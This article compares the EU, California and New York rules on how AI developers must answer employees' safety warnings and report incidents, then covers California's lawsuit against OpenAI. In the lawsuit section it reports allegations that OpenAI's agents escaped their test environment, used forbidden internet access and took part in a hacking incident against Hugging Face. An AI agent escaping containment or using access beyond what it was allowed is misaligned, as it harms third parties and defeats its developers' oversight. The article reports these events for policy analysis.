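The EU's separate directive on whistleblowers requires a company with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that, to tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do, and why. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. If the person has also gone to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in the time allowed, she can speak publicly and keep her legal protection. Most of the rules that developers have written for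 themselves set no consequence for failing to respond. But three months is far too long to wait when a model is already running, and an employee in San Francisco may not be able to use European law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It doesn't require them to answer an employee's warning. It also has no whistleblower protections, so employees have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

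| | California's SB 53 | EU code and whistleblower directive | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer the employee? | Yes, with monthly updates | Yes, within three months of acknowledging the report | No |
| Does it protect the employee? | Yes, if her job concerns critical risks | Yes, for reports of breaches of EU law | No, but general labour law does |
| When must the company report an incident to the authorities? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 72 hours |
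| Must the product team stop work while the warning is open? | No | No | No |

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. The final law instead requires companies only to describe how they use third parties.

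An outside audit can reveal that a company routinely leaves warnings unanswered, provided that the auditor asks for a list of them. It doesn't answer any of those warnings or protect the people who gave them. It would also do little for an urgent alert, because the auditor may not read about a switched-off filter until months later. Audits should be more useful to later testers, because their managers will know that someone from outside is going to read the record of warnings.

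### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both public nuisance law and that statute are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of businesses. Among other things, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents were escaping from their test environment.

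No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to understand what happened. The state will presumably use as evidence OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have" led to a faster response.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, which would cost OpenAI $200,000 at one violation each. If the court instead counted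 one violation for each misled customer, a hypothetical one million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

The court order could matter more than the money. If the state won, a judge could require OpenAI to answer certain alerts by a deadline, and an executive who ignored the deadline would be defying a court. Such an order would be as binding as any rule an AI developer has had. It would come very late, though, because Bonta sued almost six months after an OpenAI team first saw agents using forbidden internet access.

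Lawsuits like this one may also affect what employees write down. A company's lawyers could reasonably fear that a blunt alert will appear in a court filing, as messages from Meta's staff did, and advise people to raise concerns by phone. That would be bad for safety and probably for the company too. If an executive has read an alert and given sensible written reasons for going ahead, her lawyer can use those reasons as evidence in court.
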